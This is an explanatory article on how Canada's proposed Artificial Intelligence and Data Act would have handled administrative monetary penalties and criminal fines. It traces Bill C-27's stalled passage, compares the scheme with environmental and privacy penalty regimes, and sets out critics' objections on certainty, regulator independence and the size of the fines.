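# Administrative monetary penalties under Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

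## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was, and why it never became law

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on how private companies design, develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill was still before a Commons committee when prorogation formally ended the session of Parliament on 6 January 2025, so it died without becoming law.

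An administrative monetary penalty is a sum that an official or tribunal orders a person to pay for breaking a regulatory rule, without a criminal trial. AIDA would have allowed the federal cabinet to create such penalties for AI companies by regulation. AIDA itself set amounts only for fines, which a court could impose after a criminal conviction.

### Three acts in one bill

*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), prepared for the Library of Parliament, describes the three statutes the bill would have enacted. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the private-sector rules in Canada's federal privacy law of 2000. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal of three to six members to hear appeals from the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties under the new privacy act.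 AIDA was the only wholly new part, because an earlier bill, C-11, had contained versions of the other two acts before it died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021.

The tribunal had no role under AIDA because its jurisdiction covered only the privacy act. Under that act, the Privacy Commissioner could investigate a company, give it orders and recommend a penalty, but only the tribunal could impose one. Opposition MPs wanted the commissioner to have the power to impose penalties, and their dispute with the government over this eventually held up all three acts.

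### Whom AIDA covered and what it required

AIDA applied only to private-sector activity in international or interprovincial trade. According to Charland and colleagues, it excluded federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence. Regulations could exclude other federal or provincial bodies. AIDA covered people who supplied data about human activities for AI work, as well as those who designed, developed, distributed or ran AI systems.

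Most of the duties concerned "high-impact systems", a term that the 2022 text left the Governor in Council (the federal cabinet acting formally) to define by regulation. The bill did define the dangers that companies had to guard against. "Harm" covered physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, and financial loss. "Biased output" meant content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

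The main duties were in sections 6 to 12:

- Section 6: anyone who processed or supplied anonymized data for AI work had to set rules for how they anonymized the data and how they used and managed it.
- Sections 7 to 9: the person responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was a high-impact system. If it was, that person had to take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and then monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked.
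- Section 10: companies had to keep general records of these measures and of their reasons for judging a system high-impact or not.
- Section 11: whoever made a high-impact system available, or managed its operation, had to publish a plain-language description of it online. The description had to cover its use, what it produced and the steps taken to reduce its risks.
- Section 12: the person responsible had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of a high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm". The bill left the meaning of that phrase to regulation too.

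If the regulations had classed software for ranking job applicants as high-impact, a company selling it in several provinces would have had to check the rankings for discrimination, reduce any it found and keep monitoring them. It would also have had to keep the required records and maintain the required web page. Failing to publish the page would have breached the act, as would failing to correct a bias, though only the bias could have kept an applicant from getting a job.

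Short of punishing a company, the minister could have demanded its records, ordered an audit at its expense, required it to act on the findings, and ordered it to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's department, would have helped run and enforce the act. The minister could have delegated any of these powers to the commissioner, but not the power to make regulations.

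AIDA also provided for three kinds of sanction. Section 29 would have let the Governor in Council establish administrative monetary penalties for "violations", meaning breaches that officials would handle without prosecution. Section 30 would have let a criminal court fine anyone convicted of a regulatory offence, which meant breaching any of sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor. Sections 38 to 40 would have created three new general crimes, punishable by a fine for a company and a fine or imprisonment for an individual: possessing personal information for AI work while knowing or believing that it came from an offence; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did cause it; and releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and so causing someone substantial economic loss.

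### Why regulators use administrative monetary penalties

Until the 1990s, administrative monetary penalties existed in Canada only in tax laws, according to The Litigator, a Canadian legal website. In January 1993, a parliamentary finance subcommittee recommended wider use of non-criminal measures to enforce regulations. The government agreed to promote these measures, according to a manual by the Department of Justice (1994). Administrative monetary penalties have since spread across federal and provincial law.

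Administrative monetary penalties appeal to regulators because they offer an option between a warning and a prosecution. The federal transport department described the need for this option four months before Bill C-27, when it proposed penalties for Canadian ports in the Canada Gazette's *Administrative Monetary Penalties (Canada Marine Act) Regulations* (2022). In most cases, port enforcement officers who found a breach could only issue a warning or recommend prosecution. A prosecution required a long investigation, the co-operation of the federal prosecution service and time in court, which the department thought out of proportion to a minor breach. Officers therefore relied on warnings. Enforcement bodies reported that warnings did not work, and the department concluded that the law was underenforced.

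Under the proposal, an officer would send the offender a notice naming the violation and the sum due. The offender could pay without going to court or acquiring a criminal record, or could ask a transport tribunal to review the decision. The department selected 85 provisions and graded a breach of each as minor, serious or very serious. Failing to report promptly on an emergency in a port was minor, for example, while obstructing an enforcement officer was very serious. The sum would also depend on the offender's record, the harm the violation could do and any money the offender stood to gain. The maximum penalty would be $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a company or ship.

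The department expected violations to fall as a result, but this was only a forecast, and it concerned small sums and mostly simple facts, such as whether someone had ordered a detained ship to leave port. The same reasoning applies well to AIDA's paperwork duties, because few prosecutors would take a company to court over a missing web page. It is less convincing where an official would have to judge whether a company had done enough to reduce bias in a hiring system, and it gives little guidance on how large a penalty would need to be to influence a multinational technology company.

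### From introduction to prorogation

The bill took ten months to get from introduction to the end of second reading, the stage at which MPs vote on a bill's principle and send it to a committee. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the official record of the bill, shows six days of debate, then two votes on 24 April 2023, which the government won 205 to 109 and 203 to 112.

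Many MPs already thought that privacy and AI belonged in different bills. The New Democratic Party (NDP), a smaller party to the left of the governing Liberals, had secured a separate second-reading vote on the AI part. Its industry critic, Brian Masse, complained in November 2022 that the separate vote still did not allow a different committee to study AIDA (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*). In June 2023 the Conservatives, the main opposition party, moved to divide the bill into three. The Liberals opposed the motion, calling it a delaying tactic, according to a debate summary on openparliament.ca.

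The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began its study on 26 September 2023. Champagne told the committee that the government might amend both the privacy act and AIDA, and two days later the committee demanded the drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October, but opposition MPs wanted the exact wording. IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* reported that the Conservative Rick Perkins proposed adjourning one hearing before the department's experts had spoken. The committee agreed to wait longer for the AIDA amendments, which the minister supplied in a letter on 28 November (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). By then the committee had met ten times on the bill. The amendments would have defined high-impact systems by a list of uses.

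On 8 April 2024 the committee began clause-by-clause study, in which members vote on each clause and each proposed amendment. AIDA would come up near the end because it was clause 39 of 40, while clause 2 contained the entire new privacy act. The chair, Joël Lightbound, warned at that first meeting that 155 more amendments to clause 2 remained after the one under discussion, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

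Nearly six months later, the committee was still on clause 2 because of a dispute over the tribunal. A Conservative amendment, CPC-9, would have transferred the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner. Perkins argued that the tribunal would add a layer of ineffective bureaucracy. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois pointed out that all three opposition parties disagreed with the tribunal (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 26 September 2024). The Liberals had no majority, so they lacked the votes to keep the tribunal, but they had not agreed to drop it.

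They asked for time instead. On 23 September the committee adopted a plan from Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, to spend two weeks on credit card practices and return to the bill on 21 October. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that members added "unless otherwise determined by the committee" at Perkins's request. The committee met on the bill for the last time on 26 September. Members discussed CPC-9 for a few minutes, moved on to a Conservative motion about electric-vehicle subsidies and sent home the officials who had come to answer questions on Bill C-27.

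Each side blamed the other. Champagne had told reporters the day before that the opposition had spent more than a year slowing the bill. Perkins replied that the Liberals had filibustered a single amendment for five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, which Turnbull denied. Garon said, "It's everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time", and the House of Commons transcript largely supports him. The government side had drawn out the debate on an amendment it was likely to lose, and the Conservatives filled much of the final meeting with unrelated motions.

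A deal on the tribunal might have saved the privacy act, but it is much less clear that it would have saved AIDA, which had plenty of critics of its own. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Masse called the tribunal "the major blocking point" but doubted that the committee could reach the AI part and get it through the Senate before the Parliament ended. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* reported that on 21 November the committee confirmed its study would stay paused until at least February 2025, with the parties divided over both the tribunal and AIDA.

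The last attempts to revive the bill came in December. A Bloc member asked Champagne when he would offer a way around the tribunal, and Champagne said the government was willing to look at the issue and would propose something very soon, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #151 for Industry, Science and Technology*. On 10 December, Masse moved to let the committee split the bill in two, with the privacy and tribunal acts in one part and AIDA in the other. He said the Canadian Chamber of Commerce supported a split and the government had never delivered the amendments it promised in committee. The Liberals opposed the motion, according to a summary in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024).

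The government had expected AIDA to take effect in 2025 at the earliest, according to the Responsible AI Institute. The session ended in the first week of that year, with the bill undivided and still in committee. The committee had never voted on AIDA's clause or the minister's amendments to it, so the penalty provisions of June 2022 remained a proposal that MPs had debated only in general terms. The next federal privacy bill, C-36, reached the House on 15 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada.

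## The government's design: penalties left to regulation, fines fixed in the bill

The little that AIDA settled about administrative monetary penalties was in section 29. The maximum fines were in sections 30 and 40.

### Section 29 step by step

Section 29(1) of the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) would have made anyone who committed a violation liable to "the administrative monetary penalty established by the regulations". Nobody could have owed a penalty until the cabinet made those regulations, and the bill did not require the cabinet to make any.

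The second subsection gave the purpose of a penalty as "to promote compliance with this Part and not to punish". The third stopped the government from treating the same conduct as both a violation and an offence. If officials treated a missing web page as a violation, for example, prosecutors could not also charge the company with an offence over it, and a prosecution likewise ruled out an administrative penalty.

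The fourth subsection listed what the cabinet could decide:

- which breaches would count as violations, and whether a continuing breach would count as a new violation each day
- whether each violation was minor, serious or very serious
- how proceedings would start and end, what defences a company would have, and how officials would protect its confidential business information
- the amount or range of the penalties, the factors that would raise or lower them, and how the government would collect unpaid sums
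- how a company could seek a review or appeal
- the rules for compliance agreements, in which a company typically undertakes to correct a breach
- who would run the scheme and make the decisions

The law firm BLG (2022) pointed out that the power to impose penalties might go directly to the AI and Data Commissioner. The bill's wording would also have let the cabinet choose the minister, other officials or an outside panel.

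Penalties could also have reached conduct that the offences did not clearly cover. The cabinet could have made a breach of any provision in Part 1 of the act subject to a penalty, including section 19, which required companies to obey the minister's orders. Section 30 made it an offence to breach sections 6 to 12, but not section 19. A company therefore could not have been fined for ignoring an order to shut down a dangerous system unless a court treated the refusal as obstruction. The minister could have filed the order in the Federal Court and enforced it there, but a penalty might have been quicker.

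Section 29 set no maximum penalty, either as a sum or as a share of revenue. The cabinet could have set penalties at a few hundred dollars or many millions and applied them daily. Charland and colleagues wrote that the bill provided for "significant" administrative monetary penalties, but nothing in the section shows that they would be significant.

### What a penalty regulation can look like

The federal scheme for environmental breaches gives some idea of what the cabinet might have written. The *Environmental Violations Administrative Monetary Penalties Act* (2009) became law in June 2009, but officials could not issue penalties under it until the *Environmental Violations Administrative Monetary Penalties Regulations* (2017) took effect on 2 June 2017, almost eight years later.

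The regulations sort violations into types. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Policy Framework of the Administrative Monetary Penalty Regime* (2017), type A covers administrative lapses, such as failing to keep records. Type B covers breaches that could harm the environment or that obstruct an officer. Type C covers breaches that always cause harm, such as releasing a halocarbon refrigerant from a cooling system. The regulations now also include types D and E, which use a slightly different formula.

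For types A to C, the penalty is W + X + Y + Z. W is a baseline amount. X applies if the violator has faced certain enforcement action in the previous five years, Y if the violation harmed the environment, and Z if the violator made or saved money by it. The regulations fix every amount in advance. A schedule that the Government of Canada published in 2024 gives these figures for companies:

| Type | Baseline (W) | Past breaches (X) | Harm (Y) | Economic gain (Z) | Total if all apply |
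|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $6,500 |
| B | $2,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |
| C | $5,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

Type C has no addition for harm because the baseline already includes it. The highest total, $25,000, equals the parent statute's maximum for a company, as the department described it in 2017. The maximum for an individual was $5,000.

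Penalties can add up when an officer finds several violations. In a case before the Federal Court (2026), an officer had issued the company PCS ten notices, one for each dead migratory bird. Each penalty was $2,000 plus $3,000 for environmental harm, for a total of $50,000. A continuing breach also counts as a new violation each day, so at $25,000 a day, a year-long breach could cost a company about $9.1 million. Anyone who receives a notice has 30 days to request a review by an adjudicator independent of the department.

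Section 29 of AIDA would have allowed a scheme much like the environmental one, with graded violations, fixed additions and daily penalties. But in the environmental scheme, Parliament capped each penalty before the cabinet set the amounts. Under AIDA, the cabinet would also have decided whether to have a cap and what it would be.

### The fines

The maximum fines were as follows:

| Person convicted | Section 30: breaching sections 6 to 12, or obstruction | Section 40: the general crimes in sections 38 and 39 |
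|---|---|---|
| Company, on indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
| Company, on summary conviction | The greater of $5 million and 2% | The greater of $20 million and 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | A fine at the court's discretion | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
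| Individual, on summary conviction | A fine of up to $50,000 | A fine of up to $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

A prosecutor would not have had to prove intent to convict a company of breaching sections 6 to 12. The company could have defended itself by showing due diligence, or reasonable care to prevent the offence. Proof that an employee or agent had committed the offence would have been enough, unless the company showed that this happened without its knowledge or consent. The general crimes would have required a guilty state of mind, which helps to explain their higher fines and possible prison terms.

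Some law-firm guides to the bill wrongly called the 3% figure an administrative monetary penalty. It was a fine that a company could have faced only after a criminal conviction. Blakes' *Federal government proposes new law* correctly described AIDA's monetary penalty as one that regulations would establish.

The confusion may come from the privacy act in the same bill, which used the same amounts for a different sanction. Under section 95 of that act, according to Charland and colleagues, the new tribunal could impose an administrative monetary penalty of up to the greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue. The privacy act also had criminal fines, with the same maximums as section 40 of AIDA. A company that broke the privacy rules could therefore have lost 3% of its revenue after a tribunal decided the case on the balance of probabilities, while a prosecutor seeking the same sum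 under AIDA would have had to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

The privacy act also listed the factors the tribunal had to weigh in setting a penalty, including the company's ability to pay and any money it had gained by breaking the law. AIDA left all such factors to the cabinet.

#### What the maximums meant for companies of different sizes

Under section 30, a court could fine a company convicted on indictment up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. Under section 40, the maximum was the greater of $25 million and 5% of that revenue. The percentage therefore set the maximum only for companies with revenue above about $333 million under section 30 and $500 million under section 40.

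| Gross global revenue | Section 30 maximum | Share of revenue | Section 40 maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $10 million | 25% | $25 million | 62.5% |
| $1 billion | $30 million | 3% | $50 million | 5% |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 3% | $20 billion | 5% |

Small companies would have faced the highest maximum fines relative to their revenue. Even on summary conviction, section 30 would have allowed a $5 million fine against a company with $40 million in revenue, or 12.5% of that revenue. The bill set no minimum, so a court could have imposed far less.

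The bill measured revenue in the financial year before sentencing, rather than the year of the breach. A start-up that had revenue of $100 million when it broke the rules, and $1 billion in the financial year before sentencing, would have faced a section 30 maximum of $30 million instead of $10 million. The bill also referred to the revenue of "the person" convicted, with no rule for adding a parent company's revenue. The $12 billion figure assumes that the company with $400 billion in revenue was itself convicted. A Canadian subsidiary with smaller revenue might have faced a much lower maximum.

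### The government's plan for enforcement

The government's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* explained how it meant to use these powers. The government published it on 13 March 2023, nine months after introducing the bill, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Government of Canada publishes a companion document to Artificial Intelligence and Data*.

The government planned to focus on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance for the first years after AIDA took effect. It would introduce administrative monetary penalties once the industry and the rules had "sufficiently matured". It described these penalties as a flexible tool that the regulator could use directly, in proportion to the size of the firm. They might apply, for example, to clear violations where other attempts to get a firm to comply had failed.

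Prosecution was for more serious cases, such as a firm that still refused to meet an obligation after receiving a ministerial order. The minister could refer a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada but would have no say in whether it went ahead. The service would have to decide that prosecution was in the public interest. The police would investigate the general crimes separately, and the minister could not use AIDA's regulatory powers to help them.

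The companion document illustrates the difference with a firm that takes a model published by a university researcher, trains it into a high-impact system and sells it. If the firm skipped the required testing, it could owe an administrative monetary penalty once the regulations existed. It could face criminal prosecution if it sold the system knowing that serious harm was likely.

The government had a reasonable case for leaving some of the penalty scheme until later. Most of the duties in sections 6 to 12 required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations", and officials could not easily grade breaches of rules that did not yet exist. The government also promised to consult on the penalty scheme and to publish draft regulations for 60 days of comment. These reasons do not explain why the bill set no maximum administrative penalty, since both the environmental statute and the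 privacy act contained one.

The timing was also a weakness. The government expected the first AIDA regulations to take at least two years: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of further consultation and three more before they took effect. Penalties might have come later still. Until then, the government would have had ministerial orders and criminal prosecution but no administrative penalty for ordinary breaches, much like the port officers who could only warn or prosecute. The bill let the cabinet bring provisions into force on different days, so it could have delayed the fines in section 30 as well, but companies would then have had duties with no fines for breaching them.

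### Why the purpose clause matters

Section 11 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, gives anyone "charged with an offence" rights that include a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial adjudicator. A scheme in which one departmental official investigated a company and then set its penalty would have had difficulty meeting that standard. The government therefore needed AIDA's penalties to fall outside section 11.

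The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Wigglesworth* (1987) that section 11 applies if proceedings are criminal by nature or can lead to "true penal consequences". These are imprisonment, or a fine that is meant to punish or has that effect. One sign of such a fine is that it exceeds what the regulator needs to achieve its aims.

In *Guindon v Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a tax penalty of about $547,000 against a lawyer over false charitable donation receipts. The majority considered how the tax authority arrived at the amount, who received the money and whether the penalty carried the stigma of a criminal conviction. It accepted that an administrative penalty may have to be large to deter violations.

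A clause such as section 29(2) helps the government argue that a penalty is meant to secure compliance. The legal publication Lexpert describes these clauses as indicating what legislators intended, but not as being decisive. If the cabinet had set penalties far above what compliance required, the clause alone might not have been enough to uphold them.

In its Charter Statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), which sets out how the bill may affect constitutional rights, the government relied on the clause. For the privacy act, the department could also cite a maximum in the statute, the absence of any minimum, and statutory criteria to guide the tribunal, but it could cite none of these for AIDA. It noted that the cabinet would make the rules later and added, "These future rules must meet Charter standards."

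A recent competition case shows how a company might challenge a very large penalty. In November 2024 the Commissioner of Competition began proceedings against Google over its online advertising business. According to PPC Land's *Canada's $91B Google ad tech case clears its biggest legal hurdle yet*, the Competition Act sets the maximum penalty for a first order at the greater of $25 million and three times the benefit from the conduct. If the benefit cannot reasonably be determined, 3% of annual worldwide revenue replaces the amount based on benefit. Google argued that it could face a penalty of more than $91 billion, which would be a true penal consequence.

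The Competition Tribunal rejected Google's challenge in March 2026. In the Competition Bureau's *Statement by Acting Commissioner of Competition* (2026), Jeanne Pratt said the decision reinforced the tribunal's "clear authority" to order such penalties. McCarthy Tétrault's *Eye-watering but not unconstitutional penalties* explains that Google had to meet one of the two parts of the *Wigglesworth* test.

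The decision suggests that an AIDA regulation could have used a percentage of global revenue without automatically triggering section 11. This support is limited because the decision came from a tribunal rather than the Supreme Court, and because it concerned a statute that contained both a formula for the maximum penalty and a tribunal to apply it. A court reviewing AIDA's scheme would have had to examine whatever amounts and decision-maker the cabinet had chosen.

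### How the 2023 amendments widened the fines

In his letter accompanying the November 2023 amendments, Champagne acknowledged that stakeholders and MPs had most consistently asked for more clarity (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The amendments dealt with high-impact systems, international alignment, duties along the AI supply chain, general-purpose systems and the commissioner's role, but not penalties. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) combined the minister's changes with the original bill in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, and sections 29 and 30 are unchanged.

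Sections 6 to 12, however, were almost entirely new. Because section 30 made it an offence to breach "any of sections 6 to 12", the same fines would have applied to the new duties without any change to section 30 itself. These included:

- **Section 6:** whoever ran an AI system had to make sure it told people that they were communicating with AI, if they could reasonably mistake it for a person. There was an exception for some consumer products that carried a written notice.
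- **Sections 7 to 8.2:** companies offering general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields, had to assess and reduce risks, test their safeguards and obtain an outside assessment before release. They also had to make their best efforts to ensure that the public could identify text, images, audio and video as AI-generated.
- **Sections 9 and 9.1:** companies supplying machine learning models for high-impact systems had to take measures against bias and provide a document describing the model.
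- **Sections 10 to 11:** companies had to test high-impact systems before release, and those running them had to ensure human oversight. If a system caused serious harm, its operator had to stop it until new safeguards were in place and report to the commissioner.
- **Section 12:** companies offering or running general-purpose or high-impact systems had to keep a written accountability framework, including staff roles, training and risk policies.

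A company with $1 billion in revenue could thus have faced a fine of up to $30 million for releasing a general-purpose system without an outside assessment, which the 2022 text did not require. The amendments removed a few duties, including the original section 6 on anonymized data, but overall they gave prosecutors much more to enforce. They also expanded the cabinet's power to create penalties, since it could designate breaches of the new duties as violations.

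The amendments also left a drafting problem in section 30(2), the offence of obstructing or misleading officials. The offence applied to a person "who carries out a regulated activity", but the amendments replaced the definition of "regulated activity" with a new provision on the act's scope, section 5.1. A court might have given the phrase its ordinary meaning and applied it to anything that AIDA regulated, but a company charged with obstruction could still have argued that the offence no longer had a clear scope.

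Section 30(2) also protected the minister, "anyone acting on behalf of the Minister" and independent auditors, but it did not mention the commissioner, even though the amendments let the commissioner conduct audits directly. A company that lied to the commissioner during an audit could have argued that the commissioner was using separate statutory powers and was not acting for the minister. The prosecution could have replied that the commissioner was still an official in the minister's department. A short amendment would have settled both points.

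## The objections: too little certainty and independence, or too much punishment

A short amendment would not have satisfied AIDA's main critics. Academics and civil-liberties groups objected that MPs could not see the penalties they were voting on, and that the regulator would answer to the minister who promoted the AI industry. Business groups and some lawyers objected that companies would face criminal fines under rules not yet written. The two sides wanted different laws but shared several complaints.

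### Penalties that Parliament could not see

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought section 29 left out nearly everything that mattered. Scassa (2023) pointed out in *Regulating AI in Canada* that nobody knew who would impose the penalties, what safeguards a company would have or who would hear an appeal. In a blog post that the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) quotes, Scassa compared the enforcement scheme to "a rough draft sketched out on a cocktail napkin".

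The government called its approach "agile" because the cabinet can change regulations faster than Parliament can amend a statute. Scassa replied that agility depends on how a regulator works, such as whether it tries out rules with a few companies first. Moving rules from a statute into regulations could also cause delay. Scassa gave the example of Canada's anti-spam law, under which people still could not use a right to sue 12 years after enactment because the government had not drafted the regulations. The eight-year wait for environmental penalties suggests that AIDA faced the same risk.

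Supporters of the bill thought delay was the greater danger. In April 2023, 75 AI experts urged Parliament to pass AIDA quickly despite its possible flaws, according to Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing*. Champagne later argued that without AIDA, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada for many more years. This is a good reason to pass a framework before every detail is ready, but a weaker defence of section 29, because the government could have named the body that would impose penalties without knowing how the technology would develop.

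Sookman, who wanted lighter fines, also objected to the missing detail. He told the committee, "We don't know what the administrative monetary penalties will be" (Insurance Business, *Privacy lawyer says Canada's proposed AI law is "fundamentally flawed"*). He had written earlier that about 60 days of comment on draft regulations would give the public much less influence than a parliamentary committee's study of a bill.

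The November 2023 amendments did not change section 29, so they did not address this objection. Scassa said they kept "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation", according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*.

### A regulator inside the industry department

*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) argued that the AI and Data Commissioner would find it hard to criticize the minister's policies because the commissioner would be an official in the minister's own department. Scassa added that the commissioner would have no security of tenure. The department also funded AI companies, and the paper quoted the governance writer Mardi Witzel asking how it could then be "an impartial enforcer".

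Some people in industry may have shared this concern. In October 2023 the Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, helped run a discussion of AIDA with more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry. The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) reports that the lack of independence was described there as "the most glaring travesty" of the bill.

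According to the Dais, the department argued that AI was changing so fast that policy-making and enforcement had to stay close together. Officials doing the two jobs would have needed to share information, but one minister did not have to control both. Tessono and colleagues offered the counterexample of the Competition Bureau, whose commissioner is appointed by the cabinet and does not report directly to the minister.

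The November 2023 package was the government's fuller answer. In a guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, acknowledged the concern about a conflict of interest. The amendments would have:

- given the commissioner, instead of the minister, the power to demand information and order audits
- let the commissioner conduct audits directly, which included entering business premises, copying data and testing AI systems
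- required the commissioner to refuse a minister's request for an audit, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to
- required the commissioner to publish a report on enforcement every year.

The new audit power was an improvement. Under the 2022 text, a company under investigation either audited itself or chose and paid an auditor. Tessono and colleagues cited a two-year study of environmental audits, which found that auditors were more accurate when their pay came from a common fund instead of the company they audited. The amendments still let the commissioner order a company to arrange its own audit, but the commissioner would no longer have had to rely on that audit.

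The minister, however, kept the power to act on what an audit found. If the commissioner had tested a company's hiring software and found that it ranked women below equally qualified men, only the minister could have ordered the company to correct or withdraw it. The minister did not have to explain a decision to ignore an audit, although the commissioner had to explain a refusal to conduct one. The commissioner could have described the case months later in the annual report.

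The minister could also have taken back the commissioner's powers. The bill did not require the minister to designate a commissioner, and under the amendments the minister would have exercised those powers whenever the post was empty.

Critics therefore wanted the commissioner appointed differently. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) proposed making the commissioner an officer of Parliament and transferring the minister's enforcement role to the commissioner, who would have reported to Parliament each year and could have sent it special reports on urgent matters. The Dais also preferred a parliamentary appointment but would have accepted one by the cabinet, which would still have taken the choice of regulator away from the industry minister.

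### People harmed by AI

Under AIDA, people harmed by an AI system had no part in enforcing the act. Tessono and colleagues wanted people to have a right to object to automated processing of their data and to appeal decisions made with AI. Balsillie and colleagues wanted a formal way for the commissioner to receive complaints.

The November package would have required companies running high-impact systems to let "users" give feedback, but the user of hiring software is normally the employer. A rejected applicant would still have had no complaint procedure under AIDA.

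Sookman suggested a possible reply, that human rights commissions already deal with discrimination. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federally regulated companies such as banks and airlines, and provincial laws cover most others, so an applicant could have complained to a commission. But Sookman noted that the federal act lacked some of AIDA's tools for gathering information. A commission might have been unable to examine the software behind a complaint, and the official who could examine it under AIDA had no duty to take complaints. The amendments narrowed this gap by letting the Canadian Human Rights Commission pass information to the AI commissioner.

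Critics also said the government had left the public out when it wrote the bill. Tessono and colleagues knew of a consultation with the government's own AI advisory council but found no public record of what its members had said. The Assembly of First Nations complained that there had been no nation-to-nation consultation, according to Balsillie and colleagues.

In April 2024 nearly 60 organizations, companies and experts asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA and hold a full public consultation. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) published their open letter, which it announced in *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024). The signatories said that poor consultation had produced a bill that "lacks democratic legitimacy", and that their objections to its contents varied. The letter is therefore good evidence of anger about the process,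 but it does not show that they agreed on penalties.

### Prosecution for breaking regulatory rules

Companies worried instead that breaking the regulations, which had not yet been written, could be a crime. Sookman told the committee that "we have no idea what the regulations will require". The Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022 (AIDA)* (2024), a brief by its privacy lawyers, warned of "significant possible penalties for inadvertent missteps".

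The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the committee that no other country had put criminal liability into its AI legislation, and that doing so could discourage investment. It wanted to limit criminal liability to intentional and egregious uses of AI that caused physical harm or serious fraud. This limit would have changed section 30 more than the crime of releasing a dangerous system, which already required a guilty state of mind.

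In its replies, the government cited the due diligence defence and its plan to begin with education and voluntary compliance. Most duties also depended on regulations, so companies would have seen the detailed rules before prosecutors could enforce them.

Due diligence would have helped a company that tested its hiring software properly and still missed a bias. But the company would have had to prove its care in court after prosecutors charged it. The promise of a gentle start was only a policy, which a later government could have dropped. Given these replies, prosecutors were unlikely to have punished many honest mistakes, but a company in 2023 would not have learned from them what it had to build or how much compliance would cost.

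The 2023 amendments reduced two of the uncertainties. The bar association complained that AIDA's duties would discourage research, and asked Parliament to exclude research that posed no real risk and did not involve releasing AI to the public. Its February 2024 brief quoted the original text, but the November 2023 amendments had already limited Part 1 of AIDA to systems and models that companies put on the market or into use.

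Sookman also objected that a company renting out machine-learning tools often cannot see what its customers do with them. The amendments partly answered this by giving suppliers, sellers and operators separate duties, but the Chamber still thought the new duties on developers of general-purpose systems were unworkable for the same reason. It also complained that the duties for running high-impact systems would apply retroactively. This was an overstatement, because under the amendments existing systems would not have had to comply until a date set by regulation. Still, the Chamber reasonably wanted the statute to guarantee 24 months.

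### Fines and company size

Sookman thought the government might want "stratospherically high fines" to threaten large foreign technology companies, but that these would also threaten Canadian start-ups. He compared the maximum fines for companies convicted on indictment under AIDA with those in other Canadian safety laws:

| Law and offence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AIDA, section 30 | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue |
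| Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, most breaches | $5 million |
| Hazardous Products Act, any breach | $5 million |
| Food and Drugs Act, offences involving food | $250,000 |
| Food and Drugs Act, offences involving therapeutic products | $5 million |
| Food and Drugs Act, false statements about therapeutic products or causing a serious risk of injury | At the court's discretion |

The comparison supports Sookman's case on routine breaches. A company that failed to keep records on its hiring software could have faced a higher maximum than the one for most breaches of consumer safety rules. His case is weaker for the most serious conduct, for which the Food and Drugs Act sets no maximum, as the last row shows.

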